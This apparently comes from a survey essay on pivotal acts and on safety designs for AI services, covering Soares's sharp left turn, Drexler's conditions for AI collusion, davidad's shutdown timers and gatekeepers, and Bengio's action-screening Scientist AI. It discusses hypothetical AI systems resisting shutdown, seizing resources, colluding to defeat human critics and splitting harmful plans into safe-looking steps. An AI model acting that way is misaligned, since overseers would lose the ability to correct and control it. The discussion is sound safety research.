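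Research on alignment shows most clearly how a system can be safe but useless. Arbital describes a program that can only prove theorems people chose beforehand, and people discard its proofs once a machine has checked them. It is about as harmless as a powerful system could be, but nobody knows of a theorem that would save the world merely by turning out to be provable. A wiki entry, also called *Pivotal act*, likewise excludes dramatic mathematical progress that nobody explains to humans, but it counts faster-than-human progress on the full alignment problem as pivotal. An AI that made such progress would need deep knowledge of how to build powerful AI.

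Weak systems could therefore help with several of these tasks, but mostly where other people cooperate. Running human researchers as software depends least on outsiders of all the candidates, but it needs the kind of system that Yudkowsky considers dangerous.

### One act or many actors

Critch argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that planning a unilateral act does harm long before anyone carries it out. His example was a laboratory that plans to use AGI to shut down all its rivals by force, through hacking, physical sabotage, media campaigns or threats. It would need to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions would avoid working with it, and its own staff would start to distrust one another as the team grew. Once it had a powerful system, it would be under pressure to use that system before anyone could interfere. Meanwhile, rival laboratories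 would hear of the plan from former employees, fear for their property and safety, and take more risks to build AGI first.

Critch accepted that AGI could cause human extinction and that somebody will probably build an unsafe one if the world allows it. He denied that the first laboratory to build a safe AGI must therefore stop everyone else itself. He argued that such a laboratory will probably develop other surprising capabilities on the way to AGI, and that it can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger and who can then help to regulate AI. He also agreed that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet, but he didn't want the companies developing AGI to control them.

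Critch's second argument was that many actors can bring about a pivotal outcome together. One company could design the pulse devices for the AI immune system, another could build them, and several countries could install them under their own laws. He thought this would be safer because the world would change piece by piece, and easier because nobody would seem to be taking over. He admitted that it would require solving many coordination problems and didn't predict success. He also quoted and agreed with Yudkowsky's claim that there are no weak pivotal acts, and he saw the danger of any system strong enough to act alone as a reason not to let one institution try.

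Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening than his own only because it was vaguer. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another reader suspected that such a device would in practice be a missile, so a false alarm could mean firing one at China or Russia. Critch had asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that the immune system would be enough. That is reasonable in an essay about who should act, but it means he hadn't shown that any particular shared process would work.

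A shared process also has to work in time. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), Bensinger says that humanity is very likely to destroy itself within five years of inventing AGI that can reason about the hard sciences as well as people can, and plausibly within months. He would accept any way of pausing AI development for long enough, not only a single heroic act, but his deadline is an obstacle for a shared process. Critch's critics also objected that he was comparing unlike cases, since a shared process suits a world in which AI improves gradually and many groups stay at similar levels, but would be little use if one system suddenly pulled far ahead.

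One of Critch's readers described the choice as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, while an all-powerful ruler would need no special technology. Any realistic plan needs some of both, and a plan with less of one needs more of the other. People who rely on bounded services accept less technical power, so they need more political power than Yudkowsky's imagined laboratory does.

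### A political problem

Some critics go further and say that talk of pivotal acts treats a political problem as a technical one. They argue that stopping people from building AGI restricts their freedom, so either a majority must agree on rules and enforce them, or a minority with overwhelming power must make everyone else obey. One critic called "pivotal act" a nice name for a minority using force. He or she expected that making such an act the main strategy would intensify the race, because each group would think it had only one chance and none would trust a victorious rival to stop after the act.

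Defenders of the idea answered that a pivotal act need not be unilateral, since governments could use AI to make a moratorium more reliable than their existing tools allow. They added that rules strong enough to stop people training dangerous models on home computers would also be quite authoritarian, and the critic agreed that all the options were bad. Governments would still have to consent to a moratorium, but AI services might make that easier, because a country that can detect cheating takes a smaller risk when it signs.

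### Whether smaller improvements add up

Another objection is that complex systems rarely become safe through one heroic act. Firefighters may save a nuclear power station in an emergency, but most of its safety comes from layers of protection that stop small failures from spreading. On this view, looking for a single pivotal act is a mistake, and the tasks in the table might be enough together. A defender of pivotal acts replied that the world won't gradually become safe without major deliberate actions. A third participant thought people should at least be able to say which combination of plans would end the acute risk period, since several vague plans might still fail when combined.

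No single Forethought tool passes Yudkowsky's test, because none would stop a determined developer a year later. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want to bring useful applications forward, sometimes by only weeks or months, with better data, better interfaces and more computing power. They do not present this as a plan to end the danger. They also warn that coordination tools could help small groups seize power or commit themselves to extortion.

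In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Steve Byrnes (2022) was pessimistic even about defenders with powerful, well-behaved AGIs, because attackers may have the advantage and people may not trust a good AGI enough to let it defend them. He thought better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society would probably not be enough. He took more seriously options such as forcibly preventing all AGI and building a massive defence system, both far beyond what a collection of useful tools could do.

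The best case for narrow tools depends on which capabilities arrive first. If AI systems automate alignment research before the rest of AI research, safety methods might keep up with increasingly powerful models, and a head start of a few months could matter a great deal. But the two kinds of research need many of the same skills, so a model that can do alignment research can probably also help build a stronger model. Forethought proposes persuading companies and governments to give safety work a larger share of their computing power, which they would have to keep doing while their rivals used theirs to get ahead.

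## Whether dividing the work prevents a dangerous agent

If weak systems can't end the acute risk period, people who rely on services will need strong ones, and their safety will depend on how they divide the work among those services. One service might become a dangerous agent, or the services might together behave like one even if each was harmless alone.

### Soares's dilemma

Soares worries mainly about what happens inside a single service. He predicts that the services he dismissed as too weak would "fail to capture the heart of intelligence", while a service with enough AGI in it would bring back even the hardest parts of the alignment problem. He doesn't argue for this prediction there.

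Most of the argument is in his previous post, *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), which explains why he expects a sharp left turn. He predicts that the system that makes this jump will master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less on its own. He thinks it will probably do this without training in each feat, just as humans reached the Moon without evolution first selecting them for rocket engineering.

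Soares thinks abilities spread this way because good thinking is much the same everywhere. Different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to form accurate beliefs and useful plans, much as sharing out apples and counting coins teach the same arithmetic. He compares good thinking to a well that capable systems slide into. But the system's goal is a "free parameter". A system can reason effectively in pursuit of almost any goal, and no similar well draws it towards the one its makers intended.

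In his example, a fictional team called OpenMind uses games and simulations to train a system to pursue objectives described in English, let certain characters remove it from a game, answer moral questions correctly, and not convince itself that bad situations are unlikely. After the sharp left turn, the training against wishful thinking still works because accurate beliefs help with any goal, but the training to accept shutdown fails because shutdown would interfere with nearly every goal.

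A sharp left turn, as Soares describes it, doesn't require recursive self-improvement, since humans far outstrip other animals without knowing how to redesign their own brains. Drexler's precaution of keeping self-modification out of individual services therefore wouldn't rule one out.

The theory is hard to test. Soares says that correct moral answers from a language model would be little evidence either way, and he admits that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could systems that passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he can't specify the thresholds.

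His main evidence is one case, human evolution. He mentions the objection that culture gave humans their advantage, and that an AI system built in a world that already has culture couldn't repeat the leap. He leaves that argument unfinished, although he says elsewhere that much of modern human ability is in culture and textbooks rather than genes. If he is right about that, watching each silo may not be enough, because services that share notes, tools and results could build up something like a culture. The collection could then become much more capable without a sudden change in any one service.

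A later review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomous AI systems will be and how closely they will be supervised. Its author is mostly pessimistic, but this explanation gives some support to the case for services, since people can supervise a bounded job more closely than an agent that works alone for months.

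### What a middle range would require

Soares's dilemma fails if services can be strong enough for the pivotal task without being dangerous. Suppose ability could be measured on a single scale. Let U be the level each service needs for the collection to complete the task, and D the level at which a service becomes a dangerous agent. A safe range exists only if U is less than D. Dividing the work should lower U, because each service does only part of it. But both the task and the job of combining its parts must divide into pieces that need less than D. People must also know roughly where D is so that they can stay below it.

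Ability doesn't really lie on a single scale, which gives advocates another reply. Drexler sets no limit on how capable a service may be, because he thinks even a superhuman one can lack lasting goals. If he is right, D depends on how developers build and use a system as well as on how capable it is.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith asks which tasks need an agent. He defines agentic planning as using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A planner has strategic awareness if its model is good enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power. Carlsmith thinks both abilities are very useful for running a company, designing experiments or achieving political goals. Leaving them out would make AI safer but much less useful.

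However, Carlsmith warns that people have a poor record of predicting which abilities AI will need for a task based on the abilities humans use. For example, someone might have expected automated driving to require a broad understanding of what is going on, but the self-driving cars he knew of had little such understanding. This is a good reason not to assume that the middle range is empty, but a weaker reason to expect it to include a pivotal task, which would resemble political or military strategy much more than driving.

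### Ngo's trade-off

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the services model with Drexler several times, made a related objection that doesn't depend on a sudden jump. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argues that services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. On this view, a middle range might exist, but people who stayed in it would lose to people who didn't.

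Ngo doubts that many complex tasks divide neatly. For example, to write his comments on Drexler's ideas, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of those ideas, which came from conversations, reading and background knowledge and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He accepts that a powerful system may contain modules, but he expects modules that people can understand to perform worse than modules that training has shaped without that constraint. He points out that if any useful part counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and the combined services would be unsafe in all the usual ways.

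He also argues that different jobs draw on many of the same mental faculties, so it would be more efficient to put those faculties in one system, particularly if it could learn new tasks quickly, than to keep training separate services. This argument has held up well, since Drexler later conceded that language models had weakened his own argument against general systems. The claim about dividing tasks is less certain. Companies and laboratories divide intellectual work all the time, through drafts, briefings and meetings, and they lose some understanding whenever they do, but experiments are needed to find out how much AI systems lose.

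Although Ngo objected to parts of Drexler's model, he agreed that services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. He also thought a superintelligent collection of services would be much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent. But he expected unified agents to overtake such collections eventually, because the agents would have a more efficient structure and work harder at improving themselves.

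### Is the system in charge an agent?

Somebody or something has to combine the services for each new task, which Ngo thought would take a broad understanding of the world. He imagined training an "overseer" service to do it. Developers can make an ordinary service short-sighted by training it on one brief job at a time, but an overseer would need training on much longer jobs to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them.

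Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that a broad understanding of the world needn't bring long-term goals. He thought the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. He agreed that a service that acquired long-term goals would be dangerous, but people could still watch which services it called on and limit the information each one received. Ngo had expected this answer, and thought they really disagreed about how well a divided overseer would compete. They agreed that the crux was how far people can break tasks into parts.

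Ngo also asked what a service with a bounded goal would do if it found that seizing more resources would help. Seizing them would make it unsafe, but declining to would be irrational by the standard of its own goal. Shah answered that it would seize them, and that the protection comes from a time limit. The hope is that no service can seize resources and benefit from them before its job ends. That may be enough for a service with an hour to translate a document, but is much less reassuring for an overseer with a year to run a project.

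Ngo and Shah also disagreed about how long people would stay involved. Ngo expected competition to push people out, because a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's strategy or on another system's way of carrying it out. The company might then give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Like Drexler, Shah accepted this for tactical decisions, but he weakly expected people to keep making the important strategic ones at least until they had solved problems such as cancer and global poverty. He compared this to using Google Maps, whose directions he nearly always follows, though he checks that they don't lead down a closed road. Such checks needn't cause much delay, because the AI adviser does most of the thinking.

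Ngo replied that a human who is "in the loop" in this sense hardly matters, because the AI system does what it likes while someone stands ready to stop it. He compared the system to a chief executive and the humans to a board of directors. Shah agreed that an AI chief executive would be risky, but he thought that people have much more control over today's chief executives than they would have over a superintelligence with a long-term goal.

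Ngo is probably right that the human would decide little, but a board's power to dismiss an executive is still valuable if the directors can recognise trouble. A driver can see that a road is closed, but an official reading a plan to defend the world against rogue AI may have no comparable way to spot a problem. Carlsmith suggests a useful test, which is whether a human's part of the work meaningfully constrains what the whole system does. If it doesn't, it may make no difference whether a human or a machine does that part. Officials who choose among five plans from the same planning model could fail this test without realising it.

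### Which services arrive first

Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, objected that Drexler's account didn't establish whether services that reduce risk would arrive before those that increase it. Wei Dai suspected that many of the protective services need general reasoning, especially those that would guard against human failings. A narrow system that solves technical problems can increase risk without such reasoning, so it is likely to arrive earlier.

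One case he discussed was a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. Developers would have little data to train it on, and new technologies create situations that past examples don't cover. A narrow system could easily miss important consequences. A general reasoner might do better, but by the time people had one, AI would already have given them many dangerous technologies. Shah pictured each large task as a short tree, with one or two layers of services below the main question. Wei Dai worried that crucial safety services would appear only near the top of the tree or outside it.

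He therefore opposed pushing for services until people understood the order better. He thought a general agent was highly unsafe by default but that research might make it safe, whereas a world of services might be hard to make safe at all. Ngo called this a good point and withdrew his closing suggestion that researchers try to make the services model more likely.

One language model can now both advise on policy and write software, but developers can still train a model more easily on tasks where they can check its answers. They can find out in seconds whether a program runs, while they may wait years to learn whether advice about a new technology was wise. Wei Dai himself recommended very wide error bars on any prediction about the order in which AI services will arrive. For a pivotal task, the danger is that services capable of planning a defence arrive after the services that make the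 defence necessary.

### Collusion

If no single service is a dangerous agent, or people can't be sure whether one is, people could have the services check one another, but this works only if the services don't collude. In 2022 Drexler returned to a section of his report that disputes a common belief that several superintelligent systems would inevitably cooperate and act as one. He argued that people can get trustworthy answers from a group of systems even when they don't trust any of its members. He uses the same argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* to support the question-answering systems in an open agency.

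He listed six conditions that make collusion easier and six opposite ones that make it harder. The six that make it harder all depend at least partly on developers' and operators' choices.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | What people would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| There are few systems | There are many | Pay for many separate planners and critics |
| Some of the systems are enough | Every system has to take part | Let one critic's warning stop a plan |
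| The systems have similar histories and objectives | They differ, and some have opposing objectives | Train different models instead of copying one |
| Any system can communicate with any other | Information passes through a few limited channels | Restrict connections, even useful ones |
| They make repeated decisions and see what the others do | Each makes a single decision and sees little | Use fixed models that don't remember earlier rounds |
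| They all know these circumstances | They lack this shared knowledge | Leave strategic information out of training and tasks |

Drexler thinks engineers have other reasons to do most of this. Competing proposals improve the answers, critics catch mistakes, and fixed models give consistent results. He also says developers naturally give systems different information for different jobs, often leaving out the systems' general circumstances. That seems doubtful for foundation models because, as Carlsmith points out, training a system on huge amounts of internet text is a poor way to limit what it understands about its situation.

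Using different models as critics may matter more than using many critics. Suppose ten critics examine a deceptive plan, and each has a 30 per cent chance of exposing it. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.7 to the power of 10, or about 3 per cent. If they are copies of one model and always fail together, the chance that all ten fail is 70 per cent.

One reader questioned whether adding more systems helps at all, arguing that authoritarian rulers keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle can more easily find enough allies for a coup. Drexler answered that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among humans. Both claims can be true, because a coup can succeed without everyone's support, while some conspiracies fail if a single member defects. Extra critics are therefore most useful if any one of them can halt the plan.

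Yudkowsky objected that people can't expect to control the incentives of twenty systems much cleverer than they are. If all twenty would do better by cooperating, they will look for a way to do so. They could predict one another's reasoning and cooperate with those that would cooperate in return. People couldn't take part in this cooperation because they couldn't predict the systems well enough.

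Giving the systems opposing goals may not prevent them from allying against humanity. Suppose two systems each value control of the future at 1 and every other outcome at 0. If they defeat humanity together and toss a coin for control, each can expect 0.5. If humans stop them both, each gets 0, so both gain from the alliance even though they are rivals. The gain disappears only if each system counts the other's victory as a loss of 1, because the coin toss is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. Yudkowsky said that making goals exactly opposite would require far more control over a system's goals than present training methods provide. Another participant replied that one of the systems might just as well ally with humans against the other. That is possible, but the humans would need something to offer and a way to tell whether their ally was honest.

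Drexler's main reply was that Yudkowsky was thinking of minds with goals, whereas many systems could perform tasks at a superintelligent level without being such minds. He gave the example of language models, which have rich knowledge but don't fit naturally into a theory about agents. He also stressed that he claimed only that some arrangements resist collusion, so an example of a bad arrangement doesn't refute him. One reader found this standard unhelpful because people have to decide which approaches are worth pursuing. The reader is right about pivotal tasks, since people need an arrangement that they can identify, afford and test in time. Another writer found Drexler's case convincing but thought that preventing collusion would take careful design and a large group of systems. This writer expected collusion between just two unconstrained systems debating each other to become almost certain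 as they approached superintelligence.

Yudkowsky also thought the critics would add to the danger, because a critic can't catch deception without understanding it and reasoning about other minds. This is a difficult objection for an open agency, which relies on auditors as one of its main safeguards. Yudkowsky would rather build a single, narrower system that thinks only about one technology, with an alarm that stops the project if the system starts thinking about minds at all. He expected even this to fail, but thought it had better odds.

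### Agency without collusion

Services could also act as one agent without conspiring, if somebody arranges them to pursue one goal. Drexler argued that a group of rational agents need not behave like a single agent, since its members can compete and criticise one another. That is true of groups in general, but it doesn't rule out such an arrangement. Carlsmith imagines a company that wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. One system predicts how a plan would affect earnings, and another generates plans that should score well. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would call a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into tasks for other systems. Together they pursue higher earnings within the limits of law and ethics, although no single system has that goal.

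The company Carlsmith describes gets an agent because it designed one. He sees an advantage in the design because people can do some of the work, including oversight, but he expects them to increasingly slow down faster systems. He also thinks modules interacting in complicated ways could produce agent-like behaviour that nobody designed, though he gives this less weight than the incentive to build agents because they are useful.

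*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, is mainly about the unplanned case. It cites Drexler's services as a precedent, but treats a collection of services as a way AGI might first appear. A "patchwork AGI" would be a network of agents that can together do the full range of human tasks, although none of them can do so alone. In the paper's small-scale example, one agent manages the writing of a financial report, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The group can produce a report that no single agent in it could.

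Tomašev and colleagues expect economic pressure to create such networks of specialised agents, since a cheap specialist is good enough for most jobs and standard communication protocols make it easier for agents to find and use one another. The change could be gradual, or sudden if somebody introduces a better coordinating system. The network might not need a coordinator if agents can borrow or buy one another's skills. People could also be part of it. If the agents set the objectives and hire humans only for narrow or physical jobs, Tomašev and colleagues would still call the network a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. In an open agency, humans are supposed to set the objectives, but a laboratory technician who receives one task at a time might not be able to tell which kind of organisation sent it.

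Testing one model could not reveal a patchwork AGI. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do and looking for clusters of agents that keep working together. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) takes up their hypothesis and describes a gap between checking that each agent is safe and assuring that the whole system is. Soares's dilemma is about a dangerous degree of general intelligence in one silo. A patchwork AGI could have that degree of intelligence even if no silo was dangerous when tested alone.

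Even so, Tomašev and colleagues think many agents may be easier to govern than one. Overseers can record, slow or stop messages between agents and restrict what each agent may do, but they can't easily inspect the reasoning inside a single large model. They propose four layers of defence: rules for the market in which agents trade, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Together, these layers would be robust only if they tended to fail for different reasons. Human approval of important actions is probably necessary, but a capable network of agents could produce more requests than people can check.

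### Design and default

These safeguards assume that somebody designs the network for safety. The earlier paper *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies networks of agents by whether people planned them and by how easily activity passes between the network and the outside world. It describes the default trajectory as an unplanned network with no barriers, in which AI agents take part in the existing human economy.

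Commercial incentives work against several of Drexler's conditions. Developers save money by running copies of one model. Tomašev and colleagues consider the use of copies an advantage because copies are less likely to be misaligned with one another, but Drexler's list implies that it also makes collusion easier. Customers want agents that remember past work and can connect to any other service, and meeting that demand removes the limits on memory and communication. Safety checks add cost and delay, so careful developers may lose business unless buyers will pay more for certified agents. Barriers around the network also reduce the agents' value, because the agents are valuable only if their work affects the world outside.

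A government that used services for a pivotal task could accept that trade-off by commissioning different models, restricting their communications and giving every critic the power to halt a plan. This would make its own services safer, but everyone else's would still follow the default unless the government persuaded or compelled their owners to take the same precautions.

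## Two technical designs and how far they got

Drexler's open agency model assigns the roles in a large project but leaves most of the engineering undecided. Two other designs are much more specific. Davidad wanted people to prove that a plan was safe before anyone carried it out. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, wants a system without goals to screen each action an agent proposes. Both designs attracted serious funding, so their progress suggests how hard it is to turn the general idea into working technology.

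### The Open Agency Architecture

Davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) was an early draft of a plan to use AI to end the acute risk period without creating new catastrophic risks worse than the existing ones. Kolly and Segerie's *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023) explained it more fully, after discussions with him. The plan has four steps.

People and AI systems would begin by writing a formal world model, a mathematical description of how the world responds to different actions. Language models close to general intelligence would do most of the drafting, and people would check the result line by line. The world model would cover many scales, from quantum chemistry upwards, but use the finest detail only where it matters. Modelling a robot in an ordinary room doesn't require simulating molecules, but modelling a robot doing a chemistry experiment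 might, because the experiment could cause an explosion.

Other AI services would help people express constraints in the same formal language and search for situations that satisfied every constraint but still made people unhappy. Most constraints are prohibitions, such as not injuring anyone. Davidad's analogy is that you can protect people's hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, even if you know nothing about music. He hoped to define many prohibitions as boundaries the system must not cross, including the one around a person's body. Such a system could protect people from violence and pandemics, but probably couldn't cure cancer, which grows inside the boundary.

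Nobody can be sure that a single world model is right, so davidad would keep a large set of them and judge each plan by the worst case. Suppose the limit on the probability of a serious violation is 1 per cent, and three models give probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 2 per cent. The plan fails because the highest estimate is above the limit, even though the average, about 0.8 per cent, is below it. The mathematics for this kind of reasoning is called infra-Bayesianism.

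The second step is to search for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Software trains candidate policies inside the world model and rewards them for achieving the goals within the constraints. A bargaining program then calculates how much each stakeholder would gain from each policy and selects a compromise.

In the third step, people examine the policy and its proof by other methods. They might study the neural network's inner workings or try to make it misbehave. The stakeholders then decide whether to use the policy.

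Finally, the policy acts through narrow agents. It operates at a high level of abstraction and writes the reward used to train each agent. One agent might write a program, while another moves a robot or talks to a patient. Each trains in a detailed simulation of its own small part of the world. Kolly and Segerie suggest limits of about a week for the top-level policy and a minute for a narrow agent. If the results are bad, people delete the policy and repeat the earlier steps.

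### A reward with a deadline

The time limits work through the reward. For example, an agent might earn 1 point for every second of useful work during its first 60 seconds, lose 10 points for every second it keeps running after that, and neither gain nor lose points after it shuts down.

| When the agent stops | Points |
|---|---|
| After 30 seconds | 30 |
| After 60 seconds | 60 |
| After 63 seconds | 60 − 30 = 30 |
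| After 66 seconds | 60 − 60 = 0 |
| After 120 seconds | 60 − 600 = −540 |

Stopping on time is the agent's best choice. If it earned a point per second indefinitely, it could gain 3,600 points an hour by preventing people from turning it off. With the deadline, it would lose 20 points and gain nothing by spending 20 of its 60 seconds disabling the off switch. Davidad called this a shutdown timer rather than a shutdown button because it doesn't make the agent willing to stop early when someone asks.

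This gives Shah's time limits a precise form, but it has gaps. The agent can still do harm before the deadline if harm earns reward quickly, and it may leave behind a program that keeps running. Training might also produce an agent that pursues something other than the reward, and the penalty wouldn't deter such an agent. The formal check would have to catch all of this. The length of the limit matters too. Davidad originally suggested that the top-level policy might run for decades while people worked on a more ambitious form of alignment, and that is long enough for the policy to benefit from gaining power.

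### What the plan depends on

Davidad named four hypotheses and thought the plan would work if all of them were true. Kolly and Segerie raised most of the doubts in the last column.

| Hypothesis | What has to be true | Reasons for doubt in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific sufficiency | People can build and understand a world model accurate enough for the task | Much knowledge isn't in a form that computers can use, and Kolly and Segerie knew of no infra-Bayesian simulation of any size |
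| Deontic sufficiency | People can find constraints that make a catastrophe unlikely | Constraints that are good enough for a few weeks may be risky over decades |
| Feasible model checking | Software can prove that a trained policy obeys the constraints, soon enough to be useful | Checks of trained agents worked only in simple environments, though checks of other neural networks had grown from about a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022 |
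| Time-bounded optimisation | Training can produce agents that perform well and stop on time | Researchers still had to do basic experiments |

Davidad expected any failure to become obvious before anyone used the system, which would make the plan "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This expectation is reasonable if the failure is that the model checker can't find a proof. It is less convincing if the world model omits something important, because the checker could then correctly prove that the policy is safe in a world that differs from ours. Keeping a set of models helps only if one of them is close enough to reality to expose the danger.

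Kolly and Segerie objected that the plan has many parts that all have to work, and that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that would train the policies, still had serious limitations. They also thought the plan would be expensive and that the major AI laboratories would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year while the work went on. Davidad thought the world model would be one of the largest scientific projects in history but cheaper than the Large Hadron Collider. A later reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post found the comparison with the collider very implausible, and doubted that anyone could use the method to build and run a provably safe robot factory, which seemed a minimum for a useful system.

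Kolly and Segerie also objected that the plan needs systems very close to AGI. They regarded the ability to publish papers at a leading machine learning conference as the threshold for recursive self-improvement, and judged that an AI system able to build the world model would be more capable than that. If they are right, the safe design becomes possible only after a dangerous one does, and the laboratories would have to hold back just when they had most to gain from going ahead.

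They also worried about the political bargain. The plan has stakeholders negotiate the constraints instead of trying to work out what humanity values. Somebody must decide whether the stakeholders are countries, religions, companies or generations, who speaks for each and how much weight each gets. A program can calculate a compromise once those decisions are made, but most of the dispute is over the decisions themselves. This is a serious difficulty for a system that would carry out a pivotal process, though an openly negotiated bargain still seems better than letting one laboratory choose the constraints.

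Only the agents at the bottom of this design are narrow. The systems that draft the world model are close to AGI, and Kolly and Segerie say the top-level policy can function "almost like an AGI". One commenter on davidad's post observed that finding such a policy is essentially building and aligning an AGI. A system searching for that policy would also, in effect, be searching for weaknesses in the theorem. Davidad therefore accepts the side of Soares's dilemma in which a component is powerful enough to be dangerous, and hopes that people can prove enough about its behaviour to use it anyway.

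### From a world model to a firewall

The practical work began on a much smaller scale. In a 2023 roadmap for a prototype, Turan, Collins and colleagues proposed starting with decisions such as how to divide a public budget. In the simplest version, a council of experts would serve as the world model by writing down what they expected each option to do. Davidad had already written bargaining code for two parties. He and three others had also spent a few days experimenting with ways to convert continuous quantities into a form that a model checker can handle, and the results were promising when there were few variables.

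In 2024, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of ambitious research, launched Safeguarded AI, a programme led by davidad and eventually backed by £59 million. Its technical goal was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Politically, ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that people should use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies an AI's output before anyone acts on it.

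ARIA dropped the machine learning part first. ARIA (2025) had planned to give one team £18 million to develop the AI capabilities that the workflow needed. Applications were due on 1 October 2025, and the funding would have run from the beginning of 2026 until the end of 2027. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published in November, davidad said he had thought it more likely than not that they would select nobody. Recent models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations, and he now expected ordinary commercial development to supply many of the necessary capabilities. ARIA stopped the competition and moved the money to tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

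ARIA then cancelled a second round of funding for applications in physical systems, such as energy networks. It explained on its *Safeguarded AI* page that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Projects from the first round could continue. One team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. These results are useful, but far from a world model that could help people end the acute risk period.

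Nora Ammann, who succeeded davidad as programme director, published a new plan in May 2026. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. The cybersecurity work is modelled on an earlier American programme that used mathematical proof to secure software, including the core of an operating system. That software survived sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The proofs took a great deal of human work, and Ammann hopes large numbers of AI agents can now do most of it.

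According to ARIA's funding page for *Safeguarded AI*, teams will build security software in eight-week cycles while a separate group tries to break it. Awards are £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice of the funding call. ARIA had not yet named the successful applicants from the first call. The programme ends in 2027. One open question Ammann lists is how much help researchers can get from AI agents without knowing how well aligned they are.

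Davidad, now an adviser to the programme, discussed the change in *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He said that everything he had done from 2022 to 2025 assumed that countries would coordinate to make everyone with enough computing power use AI safely. He no longer thought this was politically feasible, partly because China was trying to make its own advanced chips. In 2022 he had expected the research to take five to ten years, but he now thought the method would have had to be ready already to prevent the deployment of dangerous superintelligence. He said the modelling work was on schedule to produce useful tools by the end of 2027, but was still mostly theory.

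He still believed a version of the idea was technically possible. People could keep a superintelligent system in a secure container and give it only problems with a single correct answer. For example, they could ask for the design of a protective mask with a given cost, weight and efficiency. Many designs might qualify, so they would add perhaps 50 tie-breakers, such as the smoothest shape, until only one remained. The system would have to prove that its design was the best. It could refuse to answer, but it couldn't hide a message in the design or choose a version that served some purpose of its own.

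Davidad estimated that tasks for which people could write such specifications generate 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. That covers a lot of valuable work, some of which would help with defence. For example, he imagined verified factories that could make only protective equipment. But a strategy for dealing with rival developers depends on what other people want and do, and it's hard to see how anyone could specify that problem tightly enough for it to have one correct answer.

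ARIA abandoned major parts of the original architecture before anyone had tested them together, because AI advanced faster and political agreement looked less likely than davidad had assumed. None of this shows that the architecture was technically impossible, but a plan that has to succeed before somebody builds an unsafe agent can also fail by being too slow.

### The Scientist AI

Bengio's approach requires formalising less of the world in advance. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" designed to explain and predict events rather than to influence them. Its world model generates causal theories and estimates the probability of each given the data. Its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true.

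One use for it is to screen the actions of an agent. Before the agent does anything, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the proposed action will cause harm. If *T₁*, *T₂* and so on are the competing theories, the calculation is:

P(harm | action) = P(*T₁*) × P(harm | action, *T₁*) + P(*T₂*) × P(harm | action, *T₂*) + …

The decision rule blocks the action if this probability exceeds a threshold people chose in advance, and otherwise allows it.

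Suppose the delivery service in the vaccine project wants to leave a refrigerated van loaded overnight. The Scientist AI assigns a 90 per cent probability to the theory that the refrigerator works, in which case the chance of spoiling the vaccines is 0.1 per cent. It assigns 10 per cent to the theory that the thermostat is faulty, in which case the chance is 30 per cent. The overall chance of spoilage is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3.1 per cent. If the threshold is 1 per cent, the van has to be unloaded. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would have allowed the plan.

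Choosing the threshold is harder than the example suggests. If an agent takes 1,000 independent actions, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one causes harm is about 63 per cent. People would therefore need to limit the total risk of a project as well as the risk of each action. They would also need to screen whole plans, since an agent could divide a harmful plan into steps that each look safe.

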